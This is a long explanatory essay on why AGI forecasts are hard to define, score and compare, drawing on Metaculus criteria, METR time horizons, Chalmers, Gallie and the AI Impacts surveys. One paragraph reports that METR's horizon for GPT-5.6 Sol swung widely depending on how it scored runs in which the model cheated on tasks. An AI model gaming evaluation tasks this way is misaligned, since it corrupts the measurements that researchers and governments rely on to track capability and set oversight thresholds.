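Beckstead settled the last point by naming 1 January, but the clairvoyant would still not know how large his transformation has to be. Definitions based on ability also leave gaps. Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the test allows.

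Even careful forecasters still publish undefined forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* every autumn, and the October 2026 edition has nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), asks how anyone will mark it. The report usually handles scoring well. It marks its own predictions every year, and last year's ten produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, and even its deadline is unclear, because twelve months from October 2026 end before 2027 does.

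A question can also pass the clarity test and miss what people care about. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The company's public statements were enough to settle the question, and Metaculus resolved it as "no". But that answer shows what OpenAI was willing to announce and reveals very little about what GPT-5 could do.

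### The question on "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has two much more ambitious questions, both open since 2020. The older one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It requires a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
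2. score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

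The question later got a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), but kept the same four criteria. Anyone who read only the titles would have thought the forecasts were about two different events.

The second criterion is no longer an obstacle. It uses Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Language models passed 90% on Winogrande, a test of this kind, years ago.

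The score required by the SAT criterion looks just as easy to reach, since GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tests go as far as calculus. The criterion's limit on training data is harder to meet. Developers train language models on a large share of the internet, which must contain far more than ten old SAT exams, so on a literal reading, a model that gets every question right may still fail. Outsiders can't check, because developers rarely publish a full list of their training data.

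In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys in a pyramid full of traps. Points are so rare that a program learning from its score gets little guidance. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two programs that specialise in exploration. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, at a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. The newer program reached it in 60% of runs, at a median of 43 million frames. Typical successful runs therefore took about twice the 100 hours the criterion allows, although some of the quicker ones may have met it.

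A report that a program has reached level three doesn't show that it met the criterion. Players can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

These specialist programs can't take the SAT, so they don't meet the single-system requirement. Connecting Go-Explore to a chatbot would not be enough, because the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to describe its progress and identify objects while it plays. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports the opposite weakness in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which correctly identified goals such as fetching the key but consistently failed to carry them out. GPT-4o is an old model, and its successors handle unfamiliar games far better, but someone still has to test one of them on this game and count the rooms it reaches.

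The Turing test is the most troublesome of the four. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019, and no program ever won the silver. Metaculus's administrators therefore had to decide what winning it would have required. Because earlier judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, the administrators concluded that judges should try hard to expose the machine. GPT-4.5 won five-minute games in 2025, mostly by making small talk, which is weak evidence that a model could withstand such questioning. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this criterion the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can unmask many commercial chatbots by asking for something that their developers forbid, and companies have little reason to remove those limits for a discontinued contest.

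### The question on the "first general AI system"

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), sets a higher bar. It also requires a single system, but the tasks only have to be possible for at least some humans. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the wording as it stood in March 2026, and a copy on a betting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, supplies the programming criterion. The system must:

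1. pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
3. average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, which Hendrycks and other colleagues published in 2020;
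4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

Leading language models have reached the average score that the third criterion requires. They may also be able to meet the fourth, but developers now mostly report results on newer programming tests, so a model could meet it without a published score that shows this. Building the model car takes a robot with good hands as well as a good program. De Agostini sold the kit in parts around 2021, and the question now links to an archived copy of the assembly guides. The words "or the equivalent" keep the criterion usable once the kit is no longer sold, but somebody then has to decide what is equivalent.

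The Manifold copy keeps an older rule that also required at least 75% in every subject. Metaculus had dropped this rule by March 2026. Under it, an expert who answered every question correctly would fail if more than a quarter of the official answers in any one subject were wrong. Dropping the rule was probably sensible, but forecasts made before and after the change are about slightly different events.

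### Medians that moved later as systems improved

The table gives the date by which forecasters thought each event had an even chance of happening.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 (probably) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

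Over a longer period, both forecast dates have moved much closer to the present. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on capability thresholds like these fell from about 50 years away to about five. But in the year to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later while AI systems improved quickly.

The passing of time could explain the whole change, even if forecasters had not become more sceptical about AI. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, 50% to dates before 19 April 2027 and 75% to dates before 5 June 2030. Suppose 9 January 2026 arrives, nothing has happened and nobody has learned anything else. The first 25% is then ruled out, and the new median is the date that splits the remaining 75% in half. On the original scale that is 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%, halfway between the 50% and 75% marks. If the probability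 is spread evenly between April 2027 and June 2030, the new median is November 2028.

The criteria themselves probably contributed. A forecaster who reads them closely will notice that someone has to organise a Loebner-style contest and a test that involves exploring 24 rooms. The forecast date then includes the time until someone does so, which has little to do with how clever the machines are. We can't tell from the medians how many forecasters reasoned this way, and some may never have read the detailed criteria.

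In the newest list, which seems to date from late October 2026, both medians had moved earlier again, the weak one by almost a year and the general one by nearly two, perhaps because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the October date is right, the list gives a 25% chance to dates that had already passed, those before 23 September 2026. This may not be a mistake, because a qualifying system might already exist. The rules count from the day developers first describe the system publicly, even if the verdict comes later.

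The question also closes on 1 January 2200, a date that no one now alive is likely to see. Until then, a forecaster who thinks that no machine will ever meet the criteria can't be proved right. The Future Fund's wording was better in this respect because it set a deadline of 1 January 2043, when a forecast that AGI won't have arrived can be proved right.

### When the criteria and the intended event come apart

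Suppose a company trains a language model further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas, conversation and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network does all four things and can talk about them, so it meets the single-system requirement, but it may be no better than before at anything else. The weak AGI question would resolve, though most people would reasonably deny that anything important had happened that day. Metaculus users also forecast how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, with a recent median of 28.1, and those months would be counted from the same date.

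A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, is about this risk. It will pay out if a system meets the question's criteria for general AI but the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling it AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance of that. With so little money at stake, the price is hardly any evidence about the technology, but it does show that traders can doubt a set of criteria and quantify that doubt.

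Criteria can also fail in the opposite way, by remaining unmet while AI changes the world. If one system did the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers in 2035, but no robot could fit the tiny suspension of a model Ferrari, general AI would not have arrived under the criteria, even if office workers had already lost their jobs to the system.

Criteria can also let a judge decide. The first general AI question can resolve "yes" in three ways: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts of his choice. The second lets a company with a commercial interest provide the evidence. The claim may still be true, but Aguilera Briones compares such arrangements to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The third means forecasters are partly predicting how three people will vote.

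Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the Metaculus question but left the verdict to agreement among "industry experts". One trader bet on "no" because of the written criteria, specifically the Montezuma's Revenge and single-system requirements. Another refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased and the market's creator should define the event.

Some judgement is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every case. A judge does less harm by ruling on doubtful cases early, as Metaculus's administrators did when they explained what a Loebner-style test would involve. Vague criteria also reward people for arguing about wording. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that people constantly game the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus.

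The Future Fund could have assigned its 20% probability to a question like this: "By 1 January 2043, will a named institute have published a test in which one system reaches the median of skilled adults on at least 90 of the 100 tasks listed here, at $25 an hour or less? If the institute has not published such a test, for any reason, the answer is no." The clairvoyant could answer that. But if the institute ran out of money in 2038, the answer would be "no" even if such systems existed. To avoid this, a fund could set aside money for the test when it published the forecast.

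### The cost of a mismatch

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the written criteria have a 60% chance of being satisfied by the deadline, but that the event people have in mind has only a 30% chance. The question is about the criteria, so she honestly reports 60%. Her expected Brier score on the criteria is

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Nobody with her beliefs could expect to do better on that question. But suppose a journalist reports her 60% as the chance of "AGI". As a forecast of the intended event, its expected score is

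0.3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.048 + 0.252 = 0.30

Reporting 30% would have given an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 60% and 30%. Reading one probability as another always adds the square of the gap between them to the expected score. The journalist's version has an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% always scores. The forecaster made no mistake, and better calibration on her part would not help.

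The two probabilities also don't determine how much anyone learns when the question closes. Both columns below are consistent with a 60% chance that the criteria are met and a 30% chance that the event happens.

| | The event always meets the criteria | The event can miss the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 30% | 20% |
| Criteria only | 30% | 40% |
| Event only | 0% | 10% |
| Neither | 40% | 30% |
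| Chance of the event after a "yes" | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of the event after a "no" | 0% | 25% |

A "no" rules the event out in the first column, but in the second it leaves one chance in four that the event happened, so a planner who relaxed would be taking a serious risk. The forecaster could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing, along with her 60%, the chance of the event given a "yes" and given a "no".

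Averaging a crowd's forecasts makes it harder to see that people are answering different questions. If half of the forecasters answer the written question with 60% and the other half answer the intended one with 30%, the average is 45%, which none of them believes about either event.

### Forecasting a measured quantity

A forecaster can avoid the word "AGI" and predict the result of an existing measurement instead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which participants predicted the scores that AI systems would reach on five tests related to AI research. A year later, the median forecasts were mostly close, and the forecasters now have a record to learn from.

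One of the most widely quoted measurements is the time horizon, from the research group METR. It rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so that a result means something to readers who have never seen the test. METR proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them.
2. It runs an AI system on each task several times and records how often it succeeds.
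3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
4. It finds the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the system succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success only on tasks of about an hour and a half, so the success rate has to be part of any forecast. The horizon also isn't the time the system spends working. A program might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

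Forecasts of this kind can fail quickly, which is useful. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee, discusses the writer's mid-January prediction of how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year. Within weeks, the prediction looked much too cautious. A forecast of "AGI by December" could not have been shown to be wrong so clearly by March.

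The same writer predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The prediction seemed to have failed by the summer, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the outcome was more ambiguous than it first appeared. Such a prediction leaves room for argument, for example about how much help human authors may give, which forecasters can ignore until there is a paper to judge.

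Numbers have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide what to count. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, when the testers used their standard set-up. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the model was the same in both. A forecast that some model would pass 90% by the end of 2026 was therefore right or wrong depending on which set-up counted. There is a good case for either rule, because people are allowed to remember their reasoning between moves, but the standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between companies.

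METR reported an even larger discrepancy in June 2026. It measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the horizon, although the model might have managed the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. METR had warned the month before that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even without the cheating.

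Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable triggers for revisiting their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help. In 40-hour working weeks, 11.3 hours is less than a day and a half, 71 hours is almost two weeks and 270 hours is nearly seven. If a government tied its trigger to METR's measurement without a rule on cheating, the same set of runs could be read as showing either that AI had reached the threshold or that it was nowhere near it.

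## Separating disagreement about words from disagreement about facts

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a major milestone by mid-2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AGI. Anyone who reads both as dates for AGI will conclude that well-informed people disagree by about 22 years. The gap comes partly from different expectations about AI and partly from using one name for different events.

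Researchers disagree about how much of the disagreement is about words. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about whether AGI is near to people using different definitions without saying so. Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

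### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to tell the verbal part of a disagreement from the factual part. He begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once James has distinguished the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

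Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The argument over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer was factual, because both sides knew what "murderer" meant and disagreed about what he had done.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
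2. Ask both parties to find a claim, in the words that remain, that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts, and they can argue about the clearer claim instead. If they can't, it was probably about the word.

For questions such as "What is freedom?" he uses a shortcut called the subscript gambit. If one person says freedom is the ability to do what you want and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices, he calls the first freedom-1 and the second freedom-2. The two people may then find that they agree about which kind humans have and how much each is worth.

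The method fails if the banned word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disputes, but the disputes would still be real. Chalmers thinks such words are rare. "AGI" is not one of them, because people can talk about tasks, prices and success rates instead. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean a conscious machine might find "conscious" much harder to replace, but the ban would at least show that the argument was about consciousness.

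Whether a dispute about AGI is only about words also depends on who is having it. Two people may mean the same thing by "AGI" and disagree about the technology, while two others agree about the technology and disagree only about whether to call it "AGI". The claim that arguments about AGI are "just semantics" can therefore be true or false only of particular people's arguments.

### Two dates 22 years apart

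Kokotajlo's date comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which he wrote with Eli Lifland and Halstead. The date is for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Event | Even odds by |
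|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Median superforecaster | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Median expert | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

Once we ban "AGI", the dates of Kokotajlo and the median expert no longer contradict each other. AI could replace programmers in 2028 and still need until 2050 to outdo very good judges, novelists and diplomats. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition and work for the same group, so the two years between them are a disagreement about facts. (The group revises its dates often, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November.)

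The experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that it comes before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. The overall chance that it comes by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so without the condition, the experts' date for even odds would be later than 2050.

The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when most panelists agree that it exists. This is easy to overlook. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, describes how the institute corrected an earlier report on the panel after a critic pointed out such a mistake. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI. The report had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that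 scenario would give it no chance of winning a majority.

To find out how much disagreement remains, we need forecasts from both groups of the same event, or of similar events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

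This event is much closer to the automated coder but easier to achieve, because programmers also work on projects that take weeks. Suppose replacing them requires 80% success on tasks that take a month, or 160 working hours. That is 20 times as long as eight hours, or a little over four doublings. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every six months, this adds about two years, which moves the median expert's forecast to 2032 and the median superforecaster's to 2030. The expert date is then about four years later than Kokotajlo's instead of 22, and the superforecaster date matches Lifland's. If the job requires year-long tasks of 2,000 hours, the expert date becomes 2034, about six years later than Kokotajlo's. The required task length and the doubling time are assumptions, so these figures only show the rough size of the gap.

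The share of code that AI writes would be a poor substitute for this event. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was merging. But if people still decide what to build and check the result, the company has not replaced its coding staff.

The other 16 or 18 years are the gap between the experts' dates for automating programmers and for automating everyone else in an office. Kokotajlo expects that gap to be far shorter, so the disagreement is not only about words. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with Lifland and others in 2025, machines that surpass human programmers speed up AI research so much that they surpass people at everything else within the year. If Kokotajlo and the experts both gave dates for the institute's version of AGI, they would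 probably disagree by well over a decade. Chalmers would call this a partly verbal dispute. The two sides differ by a few years about when AI will replace programmers and by many more about how long it will then take to replace other office workers. The word "AGI" hides the second disagreement, which is more important.

The experts' forecasts also suggest that they expect progress to slow down. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts forecast 2030. They may not have compared their two answers.

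### Surveys with and without the word

Surveys can also avoid the disputed word by asking about specific abilities. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People may define "Nobel-level" slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

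Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups were answering about different jobs, so a programmer who says yes and a bus driver who says no can both be right. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement mainly to different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's employees may know more than the public or be too hopeful about their product, but either way they disagree with the public about facts.

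The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one.

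The researchers had the same definition, and many presumably had access to the same AI systems, but more than a fifth thought AGI had arrived and most of the rest did not. Some may know of failures that others haven't noticed. But "a wide range" could mean half of all intellectual tasks or nearly all of them, so researchers could also agree about every task that today's systems can do and still give different answers. A shared definition doesn't remove verbal disagreement if people interpret its vague words differently.

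### Fights over a prized word

The subscript gambit depends on people being willing to give up the word, and Chalmers acknowledges that they sometimes have good reason to refuse. If a court has to decide whether a treatment counts as torture, nobody will be satisfied with calling it torture-1.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes over words never end, even though the people in them are neither confused nor dishonest. He imagined a sport like skittles with no points, referees or final. Each team has its own style, with one relying on speed and another on accuracy. "The champions" means the team that plays best, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade the other supporters to agree. Explaining that one side means "best at fast bowling" and the other "best at straight bowling" would not satisfy them, because each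 side thinks its style is the right way to play.

Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. The word credits somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people praise it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
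6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to preserve or improve the achievement.

Democracy was one of his real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to remove a government, others equal access to office, and others constant participation by ordinary citizens. All can claim to inherit the same long tradition of revolts against inequality.

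In a June 2026 preprint, Aguilera Briones applies this account to AGI but claims only that it fits in part. Calling a system AGI gives it credit, and the term covers many abilities, changes as new cases arise and has rival users who know that they are rivals. He leaves open whether these users all accept one original example.

The missing condition matters because Gallie added it to answer an objection much like Chalmers's, that the teams might be playing different games that share a name. If there is an original example of general intelligence, it is presumably the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, and Joscha Bach complains that machines don't learn as people do, so both seem to accept the human mind as the example. Legg and Hutter don't, because their measure doesn't use people as its standard. AGI therefore seems to be a contested concept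 for some of its users and an ambiguous word for others.

In Gallie's sport, one team at any moment has the largest and loudest following, and Gallie says that even its rivals might admit that it is "effectively" the champion while denying that it plays best. The Forecasting Research Institute's question depends on whether most panelists agree, so forecasters are predicting the panel's majority view, which is the equivalent of the effective champion. The question can have a clear answer even if people argue about what AGI really is for another century, but it would never have one if it required everyone to agree.

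### One survey with two wordings

The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from a survey that asked similar people about the same future in two ways. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Some of the researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for full automation of labour, when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can carry out each occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and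 to consider what is feasible instead of what employers will adopt.

The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but gave full automation only a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Full automation should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job or any other job. Full automation could come earlier, because there may be tasks that nobody does for a living. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as that of HLMI in every year, and should have reached 50% by 2047.

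The survey randomly assigned each researcher to one of the two sets of questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the two groups should have held similar opinions on average. The 69-year gap must therefore come almost entirely from the questions and from how the analysts processed the answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the researchers really expected to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for generations.

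Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they raise the possibility that "tasks" and "occupations" are not related as simply as the argument above assumes. Besides carrying out a list of tasks, a head teacher has to decide which ones matter today and keep the trust of parents. Those are tasks too, at least if "every task" means what it appears to mean, but researchers who answered about HLMI may have been thinking of separate, well-defined tasks such as translating a page.

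The two sets of questions also differed in their assumptions and in what preceded them. Only the HLMI questions told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which rules out futures where a war or a collapse stops progress. This should make the HLMI forecasts earlier, but only a high chance of lasting disruption could explain most of the 69-year gap. The researchers who forecast full automation had first given dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a very difficult job, they may have given a later date than people who read only the abstract phrase "every task". If so, their answers may be more careful.

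Respondents may also have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction. In a published report on forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation in this survey as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If they can misread the question this way, busy researchers filling in a form probably can too.

Some of the difference may come from how the answers were analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and that analysts fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and then combined the curves. Both steps require judgement. Suppose a researcher gives full automation a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 years and 25% within 50 years. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%, so that year depends on the curve the analyst chose. Such choices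 are likely to affect a median 93 years away more than one 24 years away.

Wording a question about the same event differently also changes the answer. A survey can ask for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, or for the chance that HLMI arrives within 20 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, this kind of change can move the result by 10 to 15 years.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the new medians.

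| Survey | HLMI | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has nearly halved, but the order is still wrong and the survey's authors still can't fully explain it. They invited people at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio adds that the survey probably included too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences it drew names from. This could make both dates unrepresentative, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

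A journalist who wants to report when AI researchers expect machines to take over all human work can therefore choose 2042 or 2098 from the same survey. A careful journalist would report both dates and the question behind each. Full automation should not come after HLMI, so the two answers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from this which one should change.

### What happens when definitions are averaged

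A forecaster who can't decide what "AGI" means may be tempted to average over the possibilities. Suppose she wants to check the Future Fund's 20% for AGI by 2043 and thinks of three definitions. She gives a 70% chance to machines that can do most office work, 30% to machines that can do every job at an affordable price and 5% to a transformation larger than the industrial revolution. If she gives the definitions equal weight, her average is

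(70% + 30% + 5%) ÷ 3 = 35%

She doesn't believe any of the three events has a 35% chance. An official who used that figure to plan for the loss of office jobs would think it half as likely as she does, while one who used it to plan for the largest transformation would think it seven times as likely. Misreading a probability adds the square of the error to the expected Brier score, so using 35% adds 0.35² = 0.1225 for office work, 0.05² = 0.0025 for every job and 0.30² = 0.09 for the transformation.

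The average, 35%, would be correct if the question were whether a judge who picks one of the three definitions at random in 2043 will say "yes". Someone who bets on a badly written question may have to reason this way, but they are then betting partly on which definition the judge will pick.

Averaging also makes a forecaster look more uncertain about the technology than she is. Suppose her expected dates under three definitions, again with equal weights, are 2028, 2036 and 2050. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely she spreads her probability around each date, is 4, 8 and 15 years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it has the useful property that it divides into two parts:

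total variance = average variance within each definition + variance between the expected dates

| Definition | Expected year | Standard deviation | Variance within | Squared distance from 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2028 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Middling | 2036 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| Demanding | 2050 | 15 | 225 | 144 |
| **Average** | **2038** | | **101.7** | **82.7** |

Her total variance is 101.7 + 82.7 = 184.3, allowing for rounding. About 45% of it (82.7 ÷ 184.3) comes from not having said which event she means, and no discovery about AI could remove that part. The other 55% is uncertainty about when each event will happen, which remains after she has chosen a definition.

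The size of that remainder depends on her choice. The mixture has a standard deviation of 13.6 years (the square root of 184.3), which falls to 4 years if she chooses the loose definition and rises to 15 if she chooses the demanding one. A precise definition shows how uncertain she is about one event, and she may be more uncertain than the vague forecast suggested.

These numbers are invented, and the equal weights are arbitrary. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the share that comes from definitions is about 48%. That share would be much smaller if the three expected dates were close together, as they might be for someone like Kokotajlo, who expects one milestone to lead quickly to the next.

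### Forecasts that moved under a fixed definition

When a forecaster changes a date but keeps the definition, the change must reflect something other than wording. The AI Impacts surveys come close to this for HLMI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. The median wait for HLMI therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, although only eight years had passed.

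Other researchers ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI. For that reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data with its own.

The largest change, of about 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT between them is the obvious explanation, but some of the change could come from asking different people. AI Impacts invited authors from six journals and conferences in 2023, up from two in 2022, and about four times as many people took part. The next change, of five years, is better evidence that opinion was moving, because both surveys invited authors from six journals and conferences.

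Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved his forecast further in less time. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested it might arrive around 2030 or sooner. In an October 2026 interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, he put it two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

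Five to ten years from December 2025 is about 2030 to 2035, and Hassabis's new range is 2028 or 2029. Ten months had passed, which would have shortened "five to ten years" to roughly "four to nine" even if he hadn't changed his mind. Beyond that, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. He gave no probabilities for either range, so it isn't clear how sure he was of them.

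Hassabis's definition may also have changed. Tom's Guide doesn't give one for any of the three forecasts. In the December 2025 argument with LeCun, he used the human brain as his example of a general system. In April 2026 he said that AI still lacked continuous learning, good memory and reliable reasoning, and that he expected AGI to need all of them. Both statements fit a demanding standard based on human abilities. If he still held that standard in October, he had become considerably more optimistic about how soon researchers would solve those problems. But if he had dropped a requirement, such as continuous learning, he could have given the same earlier date without becoming more optimistic.

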